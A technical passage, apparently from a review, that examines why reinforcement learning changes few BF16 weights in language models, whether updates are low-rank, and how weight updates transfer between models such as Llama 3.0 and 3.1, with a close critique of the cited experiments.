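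Most of these pushes are too small to show up in BF16. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, scales each push so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003. To change the BF16 value of a weight w, a step must be larger than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02:

0.02 ÷ 256 ≈ 0.000078

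0.000078 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 26

It takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value, though the rule behind this estimate is approximate. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.000122 apart, and a number rounds to the next value once it is halfway there, so a weight starting at an exact BF16 value would need 20 steps.

The steps can add up because the optimiser usually keeps a separate 32-bit copy of the weights, which is precise enough to record each step. The model computes with a BF16 version of that copy. If the optimiser kept only BF16 weights, rounding would erase every step and the weight would never change.

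Rounding cancels a typical update to most weights. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95% to 98% of weights were larger than 0.00077, and above that size a typical step is too small to change the rounded value. About 99% of BF16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

The researchers measured this for a practical reason. Large reinforcement learning systems often train the model on one group of machines and generate attempts on another, which must regularly receive the new weights. Sending only the changed BF16 values cut the data for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the receiving machines could still reconstruct the weights exactly.

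### The same step in four number formats

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, worked on the same problem and measured how the number format affects the count. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO and compared the weights each time the training machines sent out an update:

| Number format | Weights unchanged at each update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.54% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16 | 97.57% |
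| BF16 | 99.39% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 99.93% |

In 32-bit precision, nearly every weight changed. The changes were also spread throughout the model. Even in BF16, only 5% to 6% of its weight matrices had no changed entries in a typical update.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reportedly found much the same for a whole training run. According to Zhu and colleagues, most of the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit weights, while performance on the task did not improve. Miahi and Belilovsky cite the same paper as showing that 32-bit training removes sparsity entirely.

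The BF16 count is still correct for the finished model. A change lost to rounding has no effect on a model that computes in BF16, so most of the weights it uses are the same as before. But the count doesn't show that training acted only on the weights that visibly changed.

### One step and a whole run

The 99% figure describes a single step, but both Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after entire training runs. If each step changed a new random 1% of the weights, 37% would be unchanged after 100 steps and 2% after 400.

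Many weights stay unchanged through real training runs, partly because updates keep changing the same ones. In the *SparseRL-Sync* experiment, by the tenth update, about three-quarters of the weights that changed had changed before. Each update changed only 0.6% of weights, so the earlier updates can have changed at most about 6% of them. Small weights probably account for much of this repetition, since even a tiny step can change their BF16 value.

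### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding explains everything. Because the optimiser can add up steps in 32-bit, a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction will eventually show a change. They therefore ask why some weights get larger or more consistent pushes than others. Their explanation has three stages, which they call gates:

1. **A limit on each step.** Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts and makes them slightly more or less likely, so one step can change the model's output probabilities only a little. Zhu and colleagues measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same.
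2. **The shape of the pretrained model.** Moving the weights in some directions changes the outputs sharply, while moving them in others has little effect. If each step can change the outputs only slightly, it can go further in the less sensitive directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that updates therefore mostly avoid a matrix's strongest directions.
3. **Rounding.** BF16 hides the smallest changes, so weights that moved only slightly appear not to have moved at all.

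The first two gates rest on a simple relationship. For a small step of length d, the KL divergence is about ½μd², where μ measures how sensitive the outputs are in that direction. If the divergence can't exceed K, then

d ≤ √(2K/μ)

A direction that is 100 times as sensitive therefore allows a step only a tenth as long.

Shenfeld and colleagues provide evidence for the first gate over a whole training run. They report that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those that change the model's outputs least, while SFT can change them much more. They also found that the size of this change determined how much of its earlier abilities a model lost. Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested that reinforcement learning might preserve more of these abilities because it updates fewer weights.

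For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B-Base, using two models with similar mathematics scores. SFT rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices much more than reinforcement learning did. This evidence doesn't depend on counting changed entries. However, the limit on rotation in their theory is proportional to the size of the update, and SFT updates are usually larger, so the difference in rotation could come partly from update size.

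Their evidence about individual weights is harder to interpret. Measuring sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation, so they used "principal weights" as a substitute. They found these by rebuilding each matrix from only its strongest directions and picking the largest entries. Changes fell on principal weights less often than they would by chance, as the theory predicts. But principal weights also tend to be large, and BF16 hides changes to large weights, so rounding would produce the same result.

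The theory also has a gap, because it limits the size of each step but thousands of steps can still add up to a large change. The limit allows longer steps in less sensitive directions, but it doesn't force steps to go in those directions.

### Rotating a layer without changing what it does

Zhu and colleagues tested the second gate by changing some of the weights in Qwen3-4B-Base before training. In an attention layer, one matrix produces a set of vectors and another takes them as input. The researchers applied the same rotation to both matrices so that the rotations cancelled out, which changed the weights but left the layer's outputs exactly the same. In one of the two layers they altered, they also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer.

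Zhu and colleagues then trained the altered model and compared the weights that changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to about the level of chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the others. They take this as strong evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model causes the pattern.

The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the starting weights, but it can't separate the effect of their geometry from the effect of the coordinates used to write them down. Suppose an update changes the first of two weights by 1 and leaves the second alone. After the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same update changes both weights by about 0.71. The rotation would therefore change where the update appears even if the model learned exactly the same thing.

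The rotation also changes which entries are small. If small weights are the ones that visibly change, the overlap would disappear for that reason too.

### How much of the contrast comes from the learning rate

SFT often uses a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning, which could explain much of the difference between them. These are the numbers of steps in the same direction that a weight of 0.02 would need before its BF16 value changed:

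| Learning rate | Where researchers used it | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | Mukherjee and colleagues, frozen-weight experiments | about 156 |
| 0.000001 | Zhu and colleagues, reinforcement learning | about 78 |
| 0.000003 | Miahi and Belilovsky, reinforcement learning | about 26 |
| 0.00001 | Li and colleagues, full SFT on long reasoning traces | about 8 |

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, though they give no figures. Miahi and Belilovsky also call the learning rate the main factor. They found that reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005, so it has to use rates at which few weight changes show up.

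A low learning rate alone doesn't explain why so few weights change in long runs, however. At 0.000001 per step, 8,000 steps in the same direction would move a weight by 0.008, about 100 times as far as a weight of 0.02 needs to move for the change to show. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a rate like this and still left 86% of its weights unchanged, most of the steps must have cancelled out. When steps go in random directions, the typical distance grows only with the square root of their number, so 8,000 steps would move a weight by about 0.00009, barely enough to show.

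It would make sense for the weight updates to cancel out if most of each reinforcement learning step is noise. The rewards carry little information, and the model's attempts differ every time. Demonstrations from another model may push the weights in a more consistent direction, because they repeatedly train the model toward text it wouldn't have written.

Mukherjee and colleagues have some evidence that the share of weights that change depends mainly on how close the training text is to what the model would write anyway. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged in one case and 69% in another, much like reinforcement learning. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point during reinforcement learning made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty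 and 68.8% without it.

It's hard to say how much each factor contributes, because the main SFT figures come from published models whose developers chose their own learning rates and lengths of training. A fair test would be to train the same model with SFT and with reinforcement learning, using the same learning rate, number of steps and number format.

### Whether there are reasoning weights

The overlap between runs is the best remaining evidence for a special subnetwork. But the chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change, which is unrealistic if small weights change more easily. Suppose that each weight in the smaller half has a 65% chance of changing in a run, and each weight in the larger half has a 9% chance. About 37% of the weights would change in each run, and two independent runs would overlap by 58%. That is close to the 60% that Mukherjee and colleagues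 found, even though no weights in this example are special to the task.

The overlap also isn't specific to reasoning. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on two datasets, one of general preferences between answers and the other of mathematics solutions. Of the weights that changed with the mathematics data, 67% also changed with the general data, compared with the 37% expected by chance. The five runs with similar patterns in Zhu and colleagues' experiment included some trained only on mathematics and others only on programming.

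Zhu and colleagues also tried training different sets of weights in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They chose each set before training and froze the rest. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Weights left free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal weights | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
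| Small weights | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random weights | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the sets of weights that the theory favours worked best, but training a random set of the same size came within 1.5 points. Even training only the principal weights, which reinforcement learning supposedly avoids, came within about 4 points of training everything. The table doesn't include the untrained model's score, so these gaps could still be a sizeable part of the total gain. But if reasoning depended on adjusting a small, particular set of weights, freezing either a random quarter of the model or every weight outside the principal half should have lowered the score more.

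The changes follow a repeatable pattern that depends on the base model and the number format it uses. Training for chat, mathematics and programming produces much the same pattern, so the positions of the changed weights are weak evidence of what a model has learned or whether it already had the ability.

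## Whether full updates are low-rank in practice

In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, the updates from reinforcement learning had nearly full rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (October 2025) reports that a single direction per weight matrix is enough to keep almost all of the improvement in reasoning. These results can both be right, because rank counts an update's directions regardless of their strength.

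### Rank and strength

The singular value decomposition that TinyLoRA applies to a weight matrix can also split an update into rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As before, each piece of ΔW has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called its singular value. The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero, and the squared norm of ΔW is the sum of the squared singular values.

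Suppose a 4×4 update has the singular values 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Its rank is 4, the maximum, but the strongest piece accounts for nearly all of the squared norm:

10² ÷ (10² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 100 ÷ 100.03 = 99.97%

Two other measures take the strength of each direction into account. Numerical rank ignores singular values below a chosen cutoff, so it is 1 here with a cutoff of 0.5 and 4 with a cutoff of 0.01. Effective rank gives weak directions less weight, and here it is between 1.0 and 1.2, depending on the formula.

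A small example, with every entry rounded to the nearest whole number, shows how rounding can turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one:

```
  0.4  0.8            0  1
  0.8  1.6     →      1  2
```

On the left, the second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. On the right, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. In a matrix with thousands of rows, BF16 rounding leaves small errors with no common pattern, and these can add thousands of weak directions.

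### Keeping one direction per matrix

The test in the October 2025 paper has four steps:

1. Take the update ΔW for each matrix.
2. Keep only the strongest rank-1 piece.
3. Enlarge that piece until its norm equals the norm of the whole ΔW.
4. Add it to the base weights and test the model.

The researchers applied this to Qwen, Llama and GLM models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with several reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO and its variant DAPO. The rank-1 models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. This ratio includes accuracy the base model already had, so it differs from the recovery share. If training raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the base model would already have a ratio of 75%, and a ratio of 99.17% would mean a recovery share of about 97%.

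Other kinds of training gave very different results. In the table, accuracy on MATH-500 is a percentage of the fully trained model's, and the enlargement follows from the top direction's share of the norm:

| Training | Top direction's share of the norm | Enlargement | Accuracy, top direction only | Accuracy, strongest 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 19.3% | 5 times | 100% | 100% |
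| DPO | 11.4% | 9 times | 62% | 93% |
| Distillation on the model's own attempts | 10.5% | 10 times | 56% | 89% |
| SFT | 7.7% | 13 times | 2.5% | 47% |
| Distillation on a teacher's solutions | 12.6% | 8 times | 1.5% | 23% |

### What the enlargement does

A direction with 19.3% of the norm has less than 4% of the squared norm, so the update from reinforcement learning is very different from the example with singular values of 10 and 0.1. A more realistic example is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 of 0.8. Its top direction is more than 12 times as strong as any other, but has only 19% of the norm because there are so many others. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the weaker directions together make up almost all of the update. The update is therefore low-rank only in the sense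 that one direction can be enough for a good reasoning score.

That direction also has to be about five times as strong as training made it. When the October 2025 researchers varied its strength, accuracy peaked at about 0.7 times the full update's norm. If 19.3% was typical of the model they used, the best strength was still more than three times the original. They give no separate score at the original strength, but Ye and colleagues say the direction would be too weak to have much effect.

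The experiment therefore shows that a strengthened direction can replace the whole update, but it doesn't show that the whole update works through that direction. Several other strong directions, tested one at a time, also improved reasoning substantially. Ye and colleagues found almost no overall similarity between the top direction and a rank-1 adapter trained from the start, so the top direction isn't the only rank-1 solution.

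Enlarging the top direction also makes the comparison with SFT less fair. An SFT model that lost everything it had learned would still score as well as its base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured at 73.9% on MATH. A relative accuracy of 2.5% therefore means that the altered update damaged abilities the base model already had. SFT updates were much larger to begin with, and the test made their top direction 13 times as strong.

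The last column of the table is a fairer comparison. The strongest 90% of directions contain at least 90% of the squared norm, so the test enlarged them by at most about 5%. The SFT model still lost more than half of its accuracy, while the model trained with DAPO lost none. This is good evidence that SFT depends more on weak directions than DAPO does.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

The October 2025 paper also reports that the top direction changes almost linearly as accuracy improves. Its method AlphaRL uses this to skip part of the training. It fits a line between each matrix's top direction and the model's accuracy so far, then extends the line to the accuracy expected at the end. These are average scores on six tests for Qwen3-8B-Base:

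| Algorithm | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL added | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

The paper claims a speed-up of up to 2.5 times, which corresponds to stopping after 40% of the steps. AlphaRL closed 99% of the remaining gap in training runs that used DAPO, 66% in those that used GRPO and 47% in those that used RLOO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. However, the paper defines the target accuracy relative to the fully trained model, so anyone using AlphaRL to avoid full training would have to estimate that target.

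Wei and colleagues tested AlphaRL on three Qwen models after 15% to 20% of training. AlphaRL recovered 65% to 77% of the average gain from the full run. Their own method, RELEX, recovered 94% to 117%. RELEX writes each successive update to a matrix as one long list of numbers and finds the single pattern that best fits all of them. It then measures how strongly the pattern appears at each step, fits a straight line to those measurements and extends it.

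"Rank-1" here describes the path that the update follows during training. If an update grew from Q to 2Q to 3Q, where Q is the diagonal matrix from the introduction, the path would have rank 1 because every point on it is a multiple of Q, but each update would still have full rank. RELEX is evidence that training follows a nearly straight path, not that the updates have low rank.

The path looks very straight by the usual measure, R², which is 1 for a perfect line, but a purely random walk through millions of dimensions would look almost as straight. R² was above 0.98 for most matrices, and the random walk would give about 0.96. In one representative matrix, the main pattern accounted for 81% of the variation among the top five patterns, compared with about 84% for the random walk.

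The accuracy of the predicted models is better evidence, since extending a random walk wouldn't improve a model. From the first 75 steps, RELEX predicted a version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at step 500 that scored 71.6% on MATH, compared with 71.5% after real training. But most of the gain comes early. The base model scored 48.2%, and the model predicted for step 100 already scored 67.8%. Extending the line too far can make a model much worse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the models predicted from the first 50 steps scored 84.7% for step 500 and 22.7% for step 1,000.

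### What the rest of the update contributes

Ye and colleagues asked whether the other directions are just noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Every 10 steps, they kept only the top direction of the accumulated update and continued training from there. These models earned clearly lower rewards during training than models trained with ordinary GRPO, but did almost as well on test problems.

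They call this implicit reward overfitting. On their account, the other directions help the model earn rewards on the training problems but barely improve its reasoning on new ones. This is plausible, but replacing the update every 10 steps also disrupts training, and that disruption could itself lower the rewards. Testing both finished models on training problems and new problems under the same settings would show more directly whether ordinary GRPO overfits.

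The other directions do seem to matter outside mathematics. Ye and colleagues took several finished models and kept only the enlarged top direction of each update. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were:

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge | Harder general knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 74.3 | 52.9 | 77.4 |
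| Top direction only | 74.6 | 71.2 | 49.6 | 73.2 |

Three other models trained only with reinforcement learning lost 2.6 to 4.5 points on the knowledge and safety tests. A Llama model improved on three of the four tests, but it had also gone through SFT, and the researchers think removing most of the update undid some of the damage SFT had caused.

They conclude that the other directions maintain the model's general abilities. (The paper's conclusion attributes this to the top direction instead, which contradicts its results.) But if the starting point was the Instruct model, its safety score was 78.3 before any update, so the drop to 73.2 must come from the enlarged top direction. In the full update, the other directions may offset the top direction's side effects, or the top direction may be too weak to do harm. We can't tell which without a test of the top direction at its original strength.

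One direction can be enough to reproduce the mathematics score, but the resulting model isn't equivalent to the fully trained one.

### What this implies for elicitation

The October 2025 paper argues that reinforcement learning strengthens signals the model already has instead of adding new ones. Its best evidence is the text the models write, not the rank of the update. When the researchers had the base model continue from the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's solutions, about one sentence, it performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. An opening sentence can hardly contain the solution, so the base model must have been able to work out most of the rest itself.

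Another possible explanation for the low-rank pattern is that any training from a good starting point tends to produce it. A pretrained model may need to move only a short way to improve, and over a short distance the direction of the gradient changes little. The steps then add up along nearly the same line, whether the model is using an old skill or learning a new one. As a claim about all training, this explanation doesn't fit the SFT results, because SFT also started from good models and its updates depended on many directions.

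Ye and colleagues point out that each token contributes a rank-1 matrix to the gradient, and they take this as support for rank-1 dominance. But each token also contributes a rank-1 matrix in SFT, and the sum of many different rank-1 matrices can have full rank.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, offer a narrower explanation, in which most of the noise in rewards cancels out over many attempts and leaves a steady push toward patterns common in successful ones. They also prove that if the way the model responds to small weight changes stays nearly the same throughout training, the updates keep pointing in roughly one direction. That direction is the average change that would make the base model's own correct answers more likely.

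Straight-line fits to individual weights over the course of training had a median R² between 0.73 and 0.87 in 12 reinforcement learning runs and 0.43 in an SFT run. A weight that drifted at random would average about 0.44. The pattern held with a tenfold higher learning rate, with a different optimiser and without earlier SFT, so none of these choices can explain it.

When Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT by randomly reversing some tokens' contributions to the update, the median R² rose to 0.58. Noise therefore seems to explain part of the gap, but the R² was still well below that of reinforcement learning. The SFT run also used a learning rate 1,000 times higher than in most of the reinforcement learning runs, so noise may not explain all of the original gap.

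A poker experiment in the October 2025 paper shows why low rank is weak evidence for elicitation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base through self-play on Kuhn poker, a simplified form of the game. Its win rate against one of Google's Gemini models rose from 3% early in training to 65%, and the top direction alone gave 62%. The same training raised its MATH-500 score from 45% to 77%, and the top direction alone gave the same score.

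The model can hardly have learned much mathematics from poker, so its improvement on MATH-500 looks like elicitation. Its improvement at poker could be a new skill, although part of it may just be learning to make legal moves. One direction per matrix was enough for nearly all of both improvements, so the rank-1 test can't show whether training brought out an old ability or added a new one.

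## What it means when a reasoning update transfers to another model

A weight update is a set of numbers, so researchers can copy it from one model and add it to another. They mostly do this to avoid repeating the training, but the result can also help show where the ability came from. If a model with no reasoning training gets better at reasoning once the update is added, either it already had the ability and the update brought it out, or the update supplied the ability.

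### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, worked with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For each size, they took two public checkpoints trained on GSM8K word problems, one with SFT and one with GRPO, and subtracted:

v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Both checkpoints had learned from the same problems, so the subtraction should cancel what they share and leave what reinforcement learning added. The researchers then added v to the official Instruct model of the same size at full strength. They tested the result with and without the instruction "Think step by step":

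| Test | 1.5B | With vector | With vector and instruction | 7B | With vector | With vector and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly logic) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

In their conclusion, Zbeeb and colleagues report that the smaller model gained 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, but these gains include the effect of the added instruction. The vector alone gave 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points. They didn't try the instruction on the unmodified models, so it might have produced the rest of the gain by itself.

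Each test was run only once. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is about four problems. In a second set of GSM8K results, the smaller model goes from 45.7% to 49.4% with the vector and the instruction, a gain of 3.7 points instead of the 4.9 in the first set.

The low starting scores are a bigger problem because, as with the TinyLoRA baselines, some of the gain may come from putting answers in a form the test accepts, not from better reasoning. Random guessing would score about 11% on the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and the smaller model scored 6.7%. On GSM8K, even with the vector, the 7-billion-parameter model scored far below the 91.6% that Qwen's developers report.

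As a control, Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the vector from the smaller model. GSM8K accuracy fell to 33.4%, even with the instruction to think step by step. They take this as strong evidence that the vector contributes to reasoning, but damaging a model is much easier than improving it, and many other changes of the same size might also have lowered accuracy. Ilharco and colleagues checked for this in their toxicity experiment by trying a random vector of the same length, and the same check would help here. Accuracy did depend on the vector's strength. With the instruction, it was 47.2% at half strength, 50.0% at full strength and 48.1% at one and a half times full strength.

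It's also unclear what the vector v contains, because Zbeeb and colleagues describe the GRPO checkpoint both as a counterpart of the SFT checkpoint and as a further-trained version of it. If GRPO started from the SFT checkpoint, v is the update from reinforcement learning. If both runs started from the same model, adding v also subtracts the SFT update, and some of the gain could come from pushing the model away from GSM8K's short written solutions.

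The Instruct models could already reason, so their improvement doesn't show what the vector would do for a model that couldn't.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Zbeeb and colleagues list three conditions for a transfer. The two models need the same architecture and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and they should come from the same family of pretrained checkpoints. A network with two neurons shows why the last condition matters. It takes a number x and computes

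y = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

In model A below, the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Fine-tuning raises the first output weight by 1, which changes only the answers for positive inputs. Model B is model A with its neurons swapped:

| Model | Input weights w₁, w₂ | Output weights a₁, a₂ | Answer for x = 3 | Answer for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
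| A | 1, −1 | 2, 5 | 6 | 15 |
| A after fine-tuning | 1, −1 | 3, 5 | 9 | 15 |
| B | −1, 1 | 5, 2 | 6 | 15 |
| B plus A's update | −1, 1 | 6, 2 | 6 | 18 |

A and B give the same answer to every input. But when we add A's update to B, it changes the wrong neuron, which alters the answers for negative inputs instead. The update works as intended only with A's ordering of neurons. Even a layer with 20 neurons has more than 2 quintillion possible orderings, and nothing makes two models that start pretraining from different random weights end up with the same one. But two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint inherit its ordering.

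Researchers often explain successful transfers by linear mode connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises much above that of the worse model. Zbeeb and colleagues expect their SFT and GRPO checkpoints to be connected in this way. That only partly explains the transfer, because the Instruct model they added the vector to isn't on the line between those two checkpoints.

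### Translating updates between unrelated models

If the coordinates of two models don't match, it may be possible to translate between them. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, tried this with two image classifiers that had the same architecture but were pretrained on different sets of images. They fine-tuned one classifier on eight tasks and added the updates to the other. The second classifier's average accuracy was 51.5% with the updates and 51.8% without them.

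They then rotated each update before adding it:

ΔW_target = Uᵀ ΔW_source U

U is a rotation matrix, so the update keeps its norm and rank. Accuracy rose to 71.9% with rotations learned from 100 labelled images per task, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reached 72.9%. The rotations contain many adjustable numbers, so training them on the labels may have taught the model much of the task. Rotating a random update in the same way would show how much the transferred update contributed.

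Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, transfer the effects of fine-tuning between models without matching their weights. For each task, they make a table with a row for every test image and a column for every class name. Each entry records how much fine-tuning changed the model's similarity score between that image and that name. They then calculate an edit to another model's last layer that produces similar changes. The method works between different architectures and needs no labels. When a model received two tasks from two other models, its accuracy on them rose by 18.1 and 11.6 points, or 80% and 74% of the gain from tables made with the model itself.

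Both studies tested image models, and Park and Cho also tested some audio models, but neither study tested reasoning in a language model. Park and Cho transfer a record of what the trained model does rather than its weight update, so their method is closer to teaching by example.

The most direct way to pass reasoning between language models of different sizes is to train one on text the other wrote. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on the attempts that the larger Qwen3-1.7B-Base had written during reinforcement learning. The smaller model learned from this text even though its weight matrices have different shapes. *Lightweight Reasoning Transfer via Chain-of-Thought Vector Projection* (2026) instead trains a small converter to carry a reasoning vector from one model to another. The vector changes a model's activations as it runs,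 but not its weights.

### Carrying post-training over to a new base model

Developers often release a new version of a pretrained model, and everyone who fine-tuned the old version then has to start again. Two groups proposed in 2025 to reuse the old update. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, swapped updates between Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Each update is the difference between Meta's Instruct model and the pretrained model of the same version:

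| Pretrained model (8 billion parameters) | Update added | GSM8K | MATH | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | None | 55.6 | 17.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 | Its own | 81.1 | 28.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 | From 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 56.6 | 19.3 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | From 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | Its own | 86.5 | 50.3 | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement transferred in both directions. Adding an update to mismatched weights can easily fail, so Llama 3.1 was probably developed from the same weights as Llama 3.0.

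Lin and colleagues also added updates from the Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.0. The update they label RLVR raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.6% to 85.1%, but it includes all the post-training, with SFT and preference training as well as reinforcement learning. The update without the final reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy to 81.1%.

Transferring an update does not always help. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on three languages and transferred the updates to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy. In Sinhala it fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

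Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, did the same with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger Llama 3.1 model, with the update from Llama 3, averaged about 95% of the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, though this ratio is not a recovery share. On MATH, it scored 49.8%, almost the same as Llama 3 Instruct (50.0%) and well below Llama 3.1 Instruct (66.2%).

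Answer format probably explains the largest gain in this experiment. The update raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 1.3% to 92.3%. But the pretrained 8-billion-parameter version scored 50.0%, and the larger model is very unlikely to be worse at arithmetic.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues made up a biography of a scientist called Dr. Fantasy and continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on it. They then added the standard post-training update, which had no connection to Dr. Fantasy. The model answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him correctly, while the ordinary Instruct model answered none correctly. The facts must have come from the weights of the model that received the update, and the update led it to answer questions.

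The update may also transfer knowledge. Cao and colleagues took the update from a medical version of Llama 3 and added it to the pretrained Llama 3.1. On six medical tests, the resulting model averaged about 90%, compared with 93% for the medical model and 77% for Llama 3 Instruct. They don't give medical scores for Llama 3.1 without the update, so that model may already have had some of this knowledge.

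### Transfers of long reasoning

Meta's Instruct models don't write long chains of thought. Cao and colleagues examined models trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces, but they only compared the updates' size and direction with those of other updates and didn't transfer them. For one Llama model, the update from R1's traces pointed in an almost completely different direction from Meta's post-training update.

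Researchers have merged long-reasoning models with other models by mixing their weights. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) merged a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model with a Thai one. The reasoning model had more influence in the early and middle layers and the Thai model had more in the later ones, on the theory that later layers matter most for fluent writing. A merged model can also produce gibberish or lose its long reasoning, which are among the failures that the method in *RCP-Merging* (2025) tries to prevent. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) recommends merging weights when the old and new base models are closely related.

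Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*. They trained text models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then moved the weights of related models that also accept images 5% of the way towards those of the trained text models. This mixing also transfers older differences between the models, so they kept those differences fixed and varied only the reinforcement learning update. They used either the whole update or only the strongest direction in each matrix, enlarged to the same norm.

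On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, Qwen3-VL scored 75.0% before the transfer, 76.7% with the whole update and 81.0% with only the strongest directions. It averaged 74.1% in ten runs with random directions of the same size, so the gain depended on which directions were used. Across three model families and five tests, the strongest directions beat the whole update in 12 of 15 comparisons. But the gains were smaller for the other two models, and Idefics2 improved by only 0.3 points on MathVision, a harder test. All three models could already solve some of the problems, so this experiment can't distinguish between the two readings either.

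### Does the update carry the ability or bring it out?

The two pretrained Llama models scored about the same on MATH, but Llama 3.0 scored 44.7% with the 3.1 update, while Llama 3.1 scored only 29.9% with the 3.0 update. The score depended mostly on the update, which seems to favour the view that the update carries the ability. But the scores could also differ because better training brought out more of an ability that both models already had.

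A better test is to add the same update to progressively weaker models. If the update carries the ability, a weak model should end up nearly as good as a strong one. If it only brings the ability out, the benefit should fade as the recipient has less to bring out. Lin and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 7B, adding the post-training update of the finished model to three checkpoints from earlier in its pretraining:

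| Recipient | GSM8K before | After | MATH before | After | Following instructions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| End of main pretraining | 24.4 | 40.2 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 68.3 |
| Midway through the final stage | 63.7 | 82.8 | 17.5 | 27.7 | 16.1 | 72.1 |
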